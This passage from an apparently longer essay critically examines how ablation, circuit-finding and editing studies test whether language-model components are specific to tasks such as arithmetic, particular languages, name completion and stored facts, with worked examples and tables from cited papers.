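Selecting striking cases makes a false dissociation more likely. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who tests a hundred computers after hammer blows and keeps only the few with a specific video fault. Suppose 100 lesions all harm two tasks equally, but measurement noise gives the difference between the scores a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the most extreme lesion in each direction will show a difference of about 12.5 points between the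 tasks, so the pair will look like a double dissociation of 25 points. Retesting the selected lesions on new questions would expose the error.

### Transistors and video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers fully understand. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled each transistor in turn by holding it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

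| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Stopped all three games | 1,560 |
| Stopped two games | 200 |
| Stopped one game | 186 |

Disabling any of the remaining transistors stopped none of the games. A transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and any program can use that circuit. Disabling the transistor stops a game if the game happens to need the circuit while starting up. The usual reasoning would instead treat each of the 186 as specific to one game, and some might be called "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this apparent specificity "grossly misleading" and expect that it would not extend to other games.

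The number of transistors that look specific to one game also depends on how many games are tested. A transistor whose loss stops both *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders* would look specific to *Donkey Kong* if the only other game tested were *Pitfall*. If only two of the three games had been tested, about 257 transistors on average would have looked specific to one of them. Testing all three reduced the number to 186, and testing more would probably reduce it further.

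Jonas and Kording suggest testing simpler behaviour, such as a program that repeats one mathematical operation. The equivalent for a language model would be a task that isolates one step, such as adding two numbers, instead of a word problem that also requires reading, planning and writing.

### Off-target tasks in language models

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing the five mathematics heads lowered accuracy by about 41 points on GSM8K but by only 1 on average across four general tests, which is a good example of a single dissociation. But the model chooses between given answers in all the general tests, whereas it has to write out a solution in GSM8K. Answer length can't fully explain the difference, because accuracy on simple arithmetic fell even further. A coding test would have been a closer comparison, since it also requires a long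 and exact answer, but the paper doesn't report how removing these heads affects coding.

The same paper describes "universal heads", which matter for many tasks. Its results for these heads show how easily a poorly chosen off-target task can mislead.

| Removed from Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | HumanEval | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.5 | 68.3 | 79.3 | 68.0 |
| Five mathematics heads | 37.8 | not reported | 78.5 | 67.5 |
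| One universal head in the second layer | 1.3 | 0 | 31.5 | 67.8 |
| One universal head in the first layer | 69.4 | 0 | 46.9 | 63.6 |

If the only tests were GSM8K and MMLU, the universal head in the second layer would seem more specific to mathematics than the five mathematics heads. Adding HumanEval would make the universal head in the first layer look like a coding head. Results on HellaSwag, the test of common sense, show that both conclusions are wrong. The researchers sensibly excluded universal heads from their lists of task-specific heads, but some of the remaining heads' specificity comes from this selection.

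Averaging the off-target scores can also hide a large drop on one test. Removing five coding heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the average of the four general tests by 3.7 points, but HellaSwag fell by 9.1 points and MMLU by only 0.6.

The paper's results for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, show a double dissociation. Removing five mathematics heads lowered the GSM8K score by 40.9 points and the MMLU score by 1.2, while removing one head in the first layer lowered GSM8K by 1.3 and MMLU by 36.7. The interaction is about 75 points, and each removal did more damage than the other on one of the two tasks, so a difference in overall severity can't explain the results.

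Removing the first-layer head lowered accuracy on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects. It also reduced accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to the level of guessing. The researchers suspect that the head handles the format that the two tests share. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, did not fall, possibly because testing software usually scores MMLU and WMDP by the letter of the answer and ARC by its full text. The dissociation is real, but it may be between ways of answering rather than between mathematics and knowledge.

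Removing heads can also improve a score. *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) searched for sets of up to three heads whose removal helped with a task, then tested the chosen set on new questions. SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

Removing a head could improve one task and harm another in a small model trained equally on both. Suppose task B requires the model to multiply an input by *a*, while task A requires it to ignore that input. Training settles on a compromise, *a*/2, which gives each task a squared error of *a*²/4. If one head carries this input, removing it reduces the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B to *a*². Generic damage doesn't explain these opposite effects well. But the head isn't a module for task B, because it carries an input that occurs in both tasks.

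### Parameters for mathematics

The mathematics heads came from a search for heads that mattered to one task. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) included other tasks in the search. They scored each weight as WANDA does, by multiplying its size by the size of its inputs, once on mathematical problems and once on a general test (either MMLU or RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions). They then selected the top-scoring weights for mathematics, except those that also scored highly on the general test.

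In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, this exclusion left 1.51% of the weights when MMLU was the general test and 1.84% when RACE was. Zeroing these weights removed nearly all of the model's ability on GSM8K. Performance on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as it did after zeroing the same number of random weights. Zeroing all the top weights for mathematics, without the exclusion, destroyed performance on the general tests too. The pattern was similar in all five models tested, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters.

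The comparison with random weights is stronger than most because both interventions did similar harm to the off-target tasks, RACE and MMLU. This makes it close to a loss-matched control, as far as those two tests can measure general harm. But Christ and colleagues used the same tests to decide which weights to spare, so we would expect little harm there. They therefore tried eight new tasks. Performance fell on three other sets of mathematical problems and mostly held up on five language and reasoning tasks.

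After the ablation, the model's sample solution to a GSM8K problem became incoherent, although its answers to RACE and MMLU questions remained coherent. A model that had lost only mathematics might be expected to write a fluent but wrong solution, so the ablation may also have damaged the model's ability to write long answers. Asking it to explain a historical event in several steps would test this.

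Christ and colleagues also enlarged the selected weights, by 10% in the smaller models and 1% in the largest. GSM8K performance improved by 4–17%, which damage can't explain. However, enlarging random weights sometimes helped too. For each experiment, they also tried several proportions of weights and reported only the one that worked best.

### Neurons for particular languages

Studies of multilingual models can use each language as an off-target task for the others. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron was active on text in seven languages. If *pₖ* is language *k*'s share of the neuron's total across languages, its entropy is

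−Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*.

The entropy is 0 for a neuron that is active in only one language and about 1.95 for one that is equally active in all seven. Tang and colleagues chose the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that were rarely active in any language. They zeroed the neurons for one language at a time in Llama-2-70B and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers in six languages on a scale of 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for three of those languages.

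| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Chinese and French show a clear double dissociation, with an interaction of 2.29 points, but the interaction for French and Spanish is only 0.35 points. Zeroing the Spanish neurons even lowered the French score slightly more than the Spanish score. If Chinese had been the only other language tested, these neurons would have looked specific to Spanish, but many of them may serve both Spanish and French, or features the two languages share.

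*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) found that zeroing the neurons identified as specific to a language, about 0.13% of the total, stopped models from producing meaningful text in that language, while zeroing the same number of random neurons made no difference. This is evidence that the models need those neurons for that language, but not that the neurons matter only for that language. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) found that neurons shared between several languages are very important for each of them, so the language-specific neurons are only part of the explanation.

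Later tests suggest that the role of these neurons depends on the task. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) used Tang and colleagues' method to find language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1. Zeroing them made the model worse at predicting text, but barely changed accuracy on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. In Hindi, for example, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. On XQuAD, which asks for an answer from a passage, the share of exact answers in Hindi fell from 38% to 23%. XNLI requires only a choice between three labels, so the neurons may matter more for producing a language than for understanding it.

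*Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activating language neurons, instead of removing them, stops models from replying in the wrong language. Across four models, six languages and two tasks, activation reduced such replies by an average of only 0.83 percentage points. When Llama 3 answered questions in Japanese, activation left the language unchanged in 84% of cases, but it moved the meaning closer to the reference answer in 19% and further from it in 18%. These neurons, which Xie and colleagues chose by a different method, therefore affect more than the language of a reply.

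### Training an ablation to be specific

Researchers can also train an intervention to do as little off-target harm as possible. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) added a small trainable change to the weight matrices of Llama-3.2-1B. They trained it to make the model assign equal probability to right and wrong answers on a target task, and penalised any effect on ordinary text. They measured the model's perplexity, which was 11.1 before the change, and its average score on 24 kinds of task, which was 0.50.

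| Target task | Fall in target accuracy (points) | Perplexity | Average score on 24 kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Common sense | 21 | 11.2 | 0.47 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 43 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Moral reasoning | 28 | 11.1 | 0.50 |
| Analogies | 20 | 11.1 | 0.48 |

The trained change was much more selective than adding noise to the ten components that causal tracing ranked highest for the name-completion task. The noise lowered accuracy by 38 points, but it also raised perplexity to 104 and reduced the average score to 0.04.

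This shows that a selective change exists, but not that the original model keeps each capability in the weights that changed. Training may have blocked correct answers in a way that has little to do with how the model normally produces them. A useful control would train the same kind of change to disrupt answers to an arbitrary set of questions. If that worked just as well, the selectivity would come from the training method and not from how the model organises its capabilities.

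The off-target scores are also less reassuring than they look. An average of 24 scores could fall by 0.01 because one score fell by 0.24 and the others stayed the same. Fu and colleagues also measured target accuracy by comparing the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, while the 24 off-target tests required the model to generate its answers, so the two measures may not be equally sensitive to damage.

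### When every test uses language

Some capabilities are needed for nearly every available test. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for an equivalent of the brain's language network in ten language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, then ablated the 1% of units (here, single values in the output of each layer) that responded most strongly to sentences compared with the lists.

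In one demonstration, all five models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" before the ablation and produced gibberish afterwards, such as "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" from Mistral-7B. When the same number of randomly chosen units were ablated instead, four models still gave the original continuation, and the fifth wrote "lamb" instead of "dog". Across all ten models, targeted ablation of even 0.125% of units markedly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while random ablation had little effect.

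The units are clearly necessary for language, but it is hard to show that they are specific to it. A patient with aphasia can do a written sum or solve a visual puzzle, but a language model receives even non-verbal problems as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that after the ablation the model can't perform any task presented in words. A failure in arithmetic would be uninformative, because the model might not have understood the question. Some of the units may also be needed for all processing, like the few critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found.

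The units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, but a weak response doesn't show that the model can do a task without them. A better test would combine milder ablations with tasks that contain almost no language, such as continuing the series "3, 6, 9" or completing "17 + 25 =". If the model could still do these after an ablation that ruined its performance on equally difficult language tasks, the case for specificity would be much stronger.

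AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specific to demanding reasoning and to understanding other people's beliefs. They expected ablating the reasoning units to do more harm on harder mathematical problems. They found evidence of specialised units for reasoning in three of ten models, and for beliefs in four.

### Choosing the off-target tasks

An off-target task should be about as hard for the intact model as the target task, and the model's score on it should have room to fall. Suppose an ablation divides the odds of a correct answer by *e*, or about 2.7, on three tests with open answers.

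| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 |

By this measure, the damage to the model is the same on each test, but the middle score falls three times as far as the top score and seven times as far as the bottom score. On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score expected from guessing, not zero.

The tasks should also require answers of similar length and form. A task with long mathematical solutions needs to be compared with another task whose answers are long and must be exact, such as writing a program or a logical proof in words.

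At least one off-target task should be closely related to the target, such as French when the target is Spanish, or logic puzzles when it is mathematics. Distant tasks such as HellaSwag are still needed because they can reveal broad damage. A drop in performance on a closely related task is harder to interpret, since the two tasks may share components. If they do, the researcher can still make a broader claim, such as that the neurons are used for Romance languages and not only for Spanish.

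Researchers can use random lesions to check whether the tasks are well matched. If random lesions of several strengths harm the target task and an off-target task about equally, the two are similarly fragile. If the targeted ablation then harms one much more than the other, that is good evidence of specificity. If random lesions hardly affect the off-target task, finding it unharmed by the targeted ablation is only weak evidence. Researchers should do this check and choose the tasks before they see the targeted results, because with dozens of benchmarks, at least one will usually be unharmed by chance.

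## Are circuits specific to the tasks they are said to explain?

Researchers have rarely tested how circuits affect tasks other than the ones they are said to explain. A circuit is a small set of components and their connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour, and the usual tests measure only its effect on that behaviour. A circuit can pass these tests even if most of its components are necessary for every task.

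### Finding a circuit

Most methods for finding circuits build on activation patching. The researcher takes a name-completion prompt, such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", and writes a corrupted prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names. The researcher saves the model's activations on both prompts, then reruns the original, replacing one component's activation with its activation on the corrupted prompt. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls sharply, that component carried information about the names.

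This takes a separate run for every component, which is slow for a thousand heads and impractical for 350,000 neurons. Faster methods use gradients to estimate every component's effect at once:

effect ≈ (*a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*)) · ∂*L*/∂*a*.

Here *a*(*x*) and *a*(*x*′) are the component's activations on the original and corrupted prompts, and *L* is a score such as the log probability of the right answer. If a neuron outputs 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and *L* falls by 0.4 for each increase of 1 in the neuron's output, the estimated effect is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2.

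The estimate is poor if the slope changes between the two activations. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) therefore averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) keeps the product but changes the rules for computing the gradient. With either method, the highest-scoring units become the circuit.

### How researchers used to judge circuits

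A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. For name completion, a common measure is

faithfulness = 100% × (*D* for the circuit alone) / (*D* for the full model),

where *D* is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these scores depend heavily on how they are measured. The best-known circuit for name completion, in GPT-2 small, originally scored 87%. When Miller et al. ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%. Other reasonable choices gave scores below zero.

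The score even depended on whether the division came before or after the averaging. Suppose *D* is 4 and 0.5 for the full model on two prompts, and 3 and 1 for the circuit. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/4.5, or 89%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Scores also varied enormously between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit could match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

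The choice of ablation also affects what counts as part of the task. Mean ablation over prompts about names preserves whatever the prompts share, such as a signal that the next word should be a name, whereas zero ablation removes that signal. A circuit found with zero ablation is therefore more likely to include general-purpose components, which would make it look less specific.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) compared published circuits with random ones. It tested two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers and four that researchers had found in trained models. The tasks for those four were completing a name, repeating a sequence, choosing a year later than a given one, and predicting a variable name in a Python function's documentation.

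For each of the four circuits, they drew 100 random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. Removing the published circuit did significantly more harm than removing the random ones. When they drew the random circuits from the whole model instead, allowing overlap with the published circuit, this held for every circuit except the Python one.

The four circuits did less well on stricter tests, and only the two built-in circuits passed them all. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the years circuit, and about 20% of those in the names circuit, without reducing faithfulness. For these two tasks, replacing every activation in the model with activations from a corrupted prompt did less harm than replacing only those in the circuit. Replacing only the circuit's activations may have caused spoofing, since it mixes activations from two prompts.

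Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits are far from random, though not ideal. But they tested each circuit only on its own task, so we can't tell from their results whether it is specific to that task.

### Six tasks compared

Li and Subramani ran the missing comparison on two-digit addition, Boolean logic, name completion, and three multiple-choice tests. One test asks about the colours of objects in a passage, and the other two are the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of science questions. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

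They used EAP-IG or RelP to score every unit on each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit is the set of units that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its examples. They built some circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks and others from individual neurons. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples from each task.

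To test necessity, they used a type-matched random control drawn from outside the circuit, which they call a capacity-conserved control. They define

necessity = (*A*(control) − *A*(circuit)) / *A*(intact),

where *A* is accuracy after ablating the control or the circuit, or with nothing ablated. If accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 60% after ablating the control and 20% after ablating the circuit, necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5.

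To test specificity, they ablated the circuits for all six tasks and compared the effects on one task, A:

specificity gap = (drop on A from ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A from ablating the other five circuits).

If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition performance by 62 points and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 60 on average, the gap is only 2 points. The gap compares several ablations on the same task, so it doesn't grow just because any damage easily disrupts that task.

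The necessity and gap values in the table are averages over models and tasks. Overlap is the typical share of an example's selected units that also belong to the task's circuit.

| Units and method | Overlap | Necessity | Gap (points) | Gap under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
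| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The circuits made of whole components recurred across examples, and ablating them did more harm than the control ablations, but ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much. The neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks, though the neurons that mattered mostly differed from one example to the next. Both patterns held under mean ablation, so zeroing did not cause them.

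### How far the component result goes

The sizes of the EAP-IG circuits make the gap of 0.7 points less surprising. In all five models, every task's circuit contains more than half of the MLP blocks. The addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Zeroing that much of a model would probably ruin its performance on almost any task, so the gap would be close to zero whether or not the circuits contained specialised parts.

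The control also fails for circuits that contain every MLP block, because a control from outside the circuit can't contain any. The necessity scores for these circuits may therefore partly reflect that losing MLP blocks does more harm than losing heads.

RelP selected fewer MLP blocks, and its results varied more between models. The gap was about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. But average necessity was only 0.11, so these circuits did little more harm than their controls.

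A better test is to separate the components that two tasks' circuits share from those that belong to only one. Li and Subramani did this for pairs of tasks and ablated each group separately. They considered only components that appeared in the circuits for every example of a task. Removing the shared components did the most harm on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

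Addition was the clear exception. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. In most models, an addition circuit made from only the top 1% of components was also specific to addition. Whole components can therefore be specific to a task, but this can be hard to see in a large circuit that includes many general-purpose components.

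In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to whatever the task required, such as the digits in addition and the names in name completion. The third divided its attention between the starting marker and the prompt. So the heads seem to have general roles, but Li and Subramani did not examine what the MLP blocks do.

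The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Do smaller units solve the problem?

The neuron results are harder to attribute to general damage. The specificity gap doesn't control for severity, since ablating a larger circuit may do more harm to every task, and the neuron circuits vary greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for ARC's challenging questions has about 170 neurons, while the circuit for the questions about colours has nearly 6,900. But a difference in severity can't easily explain why ablating the small circuit removed more than half of the model's accuracy on ARC's challenging questions, while ablating the other circuits removed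 less than a third on average.

A circuit that is specific to a task may still be a poor description of how the model does that task. The neuron circuit typically covers only about 4% of the neurons selected for a given example. For name completion, ablating the circuit didn't lower accuracy.

An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that most name-completion prompts shared left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own highest-scoring features instead lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the wording of the prompts, while the features that identify the name differ from prompt to prompt.

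Across the six tasks, the feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits but had about a tenth as many units. The feature circuits were somewhat more consistent across examples than the neuron circuits, but far less consistent than circuits of whole components. All these results come from small models and tasks that don't require a long answer, so the trade-off between specificity and consistency may differ in larger models or on tasks that do.

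### Does a shared component mean a shared algorithm?

Li and Subramani's results also weaken an earlier argument from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared name completion with a task in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. They took this as evidence that the model solves both tasks in largely the same way, by detecting a repeated word and using it to decide which word to copy.

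Two random sets of about 28 heads from the model's 384 would share about two, so the overlap is far greater than chance. But a random set is again a weak comparison, because heads that every task needs would appear in both circuits even if the tasks used different algorithms. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits overlapped even more, at 83% and 88%, across tasks as different as addition and science questions.

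That comparison is loose, because the Gemma circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, whereas Merullo and colleagues counted only heads. They also note that the known circuit for choosing a later year shares essentially no heads with the one for name completion. This is evidence against the existence of a large set of heads that every task needs, but it comes from the smaller GPT-2 model. A circuit for an unrelated task in GPT-2 Medium would be a better control.

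Merullo and colleagues had evidence beyond the overlap. In name completion, some heads stop the model from copying the wrong name. These heads gave no useful signal in the colour task, where the model was right only 49.6% of the time. When the researchers forced four heads to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The heads that copy the answer also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name-completion circuit.

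This is good evidence that the same heads can do the same job in both tasks. But the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong, so the result doesn't show that the unaltered model uses all of these heads in this way.

Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may not be a fault. A model that applies one operation, such as finding an earlier word and copying it, to many tasks may generalise better than one with separate machinery for each task. If so, researchers should describe a shared component by its operation, not by the task where they found it. They can test a description such as "copying" by ablating the component on several tasks that need copying and several that do not.

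Conversely, circuits with different components don't always implement different algorithms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model must repeat a sequence of tokens. They grouped tokens by how common they were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found for only one group generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

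Even repeated searches on the same group of tokens produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that the models used different components for each rule, and the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. One assumption is that the connections' contributions to the answer roughly add up. Suppose ten connections each add 1 to the right answer's logit, and the model gives that answer only if the total is at least 5. Any five connections are then sufficient, so no single connection is necessary. There are 252 possible circuits of five connections, and some pairs of them have no connection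 in common.

### Matched subsets in a model of logical proofs

The conclusion can also depend on details of the comparison that few readers would think to check. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Some proofs used a single rule, such as inferring "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q* separately, and others used several.

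In one comparison of the ten most important attention heads in each of two models, the overlap between the lists was 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many heads had the same score, and the code broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered head, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

Sheng and Fu also tested whether a circuit from the wrong task could replace the right one. For each proof that combined rules, they kept only the circuits for the rules it needed and ablated the rest of the model. In models trained without forcing any weights to zero, this preserved 92.6% of the correct predictions. Keeping circuits for less closely related rules preserved 77.4%, and keeping random components of matching size and layer preserved 29.8%. So about three-quarters of the right circuits' advantage over random components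 did not depend on having the right rules. Sheng and Fu suspect that the shared format of the proofs explains some of it.

Their most direct test of specificity targeted "bridge" units, which are in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its individual rules. In one model, which had three-quarters of its weights fixed at zero, they replaced the activations of all bridge units with averages. Accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

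This may be weaker evidence than it looks that the bridge units specifically combine rules, because the combined proofs could be easier to disrupt and the ablations were large, with more than 20,000 units removed for some tasks. Sheng and Fu therefore compared smaller sets of bridge units with equal numbers of other units, matched by type, layer and score from the extraction method. A set's selectivity is the drop that ablating it causes on the combined proof minus the average drop on the two single-rule proofs. Subtracting the other units' selectivity from that of the bridge units gives an interaction like the one for a double dissociation. The bridge units were more selective on some tasks but not on others.

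A positive difference in selectivity can also mislead. Suppose removing the bridge units lowers accuracy by 2 points on the combined proof and leaves it unchanged on the single-rule proofs, for a selectivity of 2. If removing the other units lowers accuracy by 30 points on the combined proof and 40 on the single-rule proofs, their selectivity is −10. The difference is 12 points in favour of the bridge units, although removing them barely changed accuracy. Sheng and Fu found such differences in some tasks, so they report the separate accuracies.

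A weak result in the matched comparison doesn't rule out specificity, because close matching left fewer units to compare. In the task where removing all the bridge units did the most harm, only 5,010 of the 20,509 bridge units had a suitable match. Removing that quarter may do little if the remaining bridge units can still combine the rules.

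## Does a successful edit show where a fact or trait is stored?

Most of the experiments so far broke part of a model and measured what it could no longer do. An edit is meant to make the model do something new and specific, such as saying that the Louvre is in Rome. Generic damage can't easily explain a success, because damage alone is unlikely to make a model answer "Rome". Some researchers have therefore treated a successful edit as evidence that they had found where the model stores a fact. But the inference fails if the same edit would have worked just as well elsewhere in the model.

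### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single facts in BERT, using prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each neuron in the MLP blocks by

score = *a* × (average slope of *P* as the neuron's output rises from 0 to *a*),

where *a* is the neuron's normal output and *P* is the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most phrasings of a fact, which left about four per fact.

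Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their outputs raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of control neurons, chosen for their large outputs, lowered the probability by only 1.5%. On web text that mentioned the facts, the control neurons' outputs averaged about five times those of the knowledge neurons, so a difference in output size probably doesn't explain the result.

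But the test is partly circular. An average slope multiplied by a distance is the total change, so a neuron's score equals the drop in the correct answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. Dai and colleagues selected neurons with high scores and then found that removing them lowered this probability, apparently on the same prompts.

Their evidence for specificity is better. For each of four relations, such as place of birth, they erased the 20 neurons that appeared most often. Erasing the neurons for place of birth raised perplexity by 107% on facts about that relation and by 1% on facts about other relations. For place of work, the increases were 141% and 10%.

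They also tried to replace facts by writing a new answer into the weights that carry each neuron's output onwards. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, but in none when they edited random neurons instead. However, those weights are multiplied by the neuron's output, so editing them has almost no effect if the neuron is nearly inactive. Random neurons with equally large outputs would have been a fairer control.

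Later studies questioned whether such neurons store facts at all. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, but it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns although no rule of grammar requires it. The neuron may therefore reflect which words tend to occur together. In the tests they report, zeroing the neurons reversed the model's choice between a right and a wrong word in at most 5.2% of sentences. A 29% fall in the right word's probability, for example from 60% to 43%, can also leave it the most likely answer.

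Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, compared knowledge neurons with random ones in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Zeroing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. These percentages don't reflect how far the probability fell, so zeroing the knowledge neurons could still have had a much larger average effect.

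Which neurons a search finds also depends on how the question is worded. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) used three search methods on Llama-3-8B. For 77% of facts, all three found largely different neurons for different phrasings. The table shows what happened when the team zeroed the neurons for one phrasing of a fact or for all its phrasings. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

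| Facts and neurons zeroed | Fact erased in other phrasings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent facts, one phrasing | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, all phrasings | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Consistent facts, all phrasings | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |

For most facts, erasing the answer in every phrasing came with severe general damage. A model whose perplexity has doubled will no longer answer many questions correctly, so without a loss-matched control we can't tell how much of the 0.40 is specific to the fact.

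The model may also store some facts redundantly. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neurons where zeroing either one alone had little effect but zeroing both lowered the probability of the answer. The paper infers that both neurons store the same fact, although two small effects that add up could produce the same pattern.

### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in layers instead of neurons. They developed causal tracing, the method that hides a subject with noise and then restores one part of the model at a time. On a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model without noise, then with noise in the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and then with the same noise but with one token's activation at one layer copied back from the first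 run. If *P* is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

tracing effect = (*P* restored − *P* noisy) / (*P* clean − *P* noisy).

In one example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring one activation raised that probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name.

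To test this, they built the editing method ROME, which treats the last matrix of an MLP block, *W*, as a memory. The matrix receives a key *k*, a vector that identifies the subject, and returns a value *v*, a vector that carries information about it. To insert a new fact, ROME

1. averages the input to *W* over about 50 short texts that end with the subject's name, which gives *k*;
2. searches for a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it continues a phrase like "The Space Needle is a";
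3. changes the matrix to

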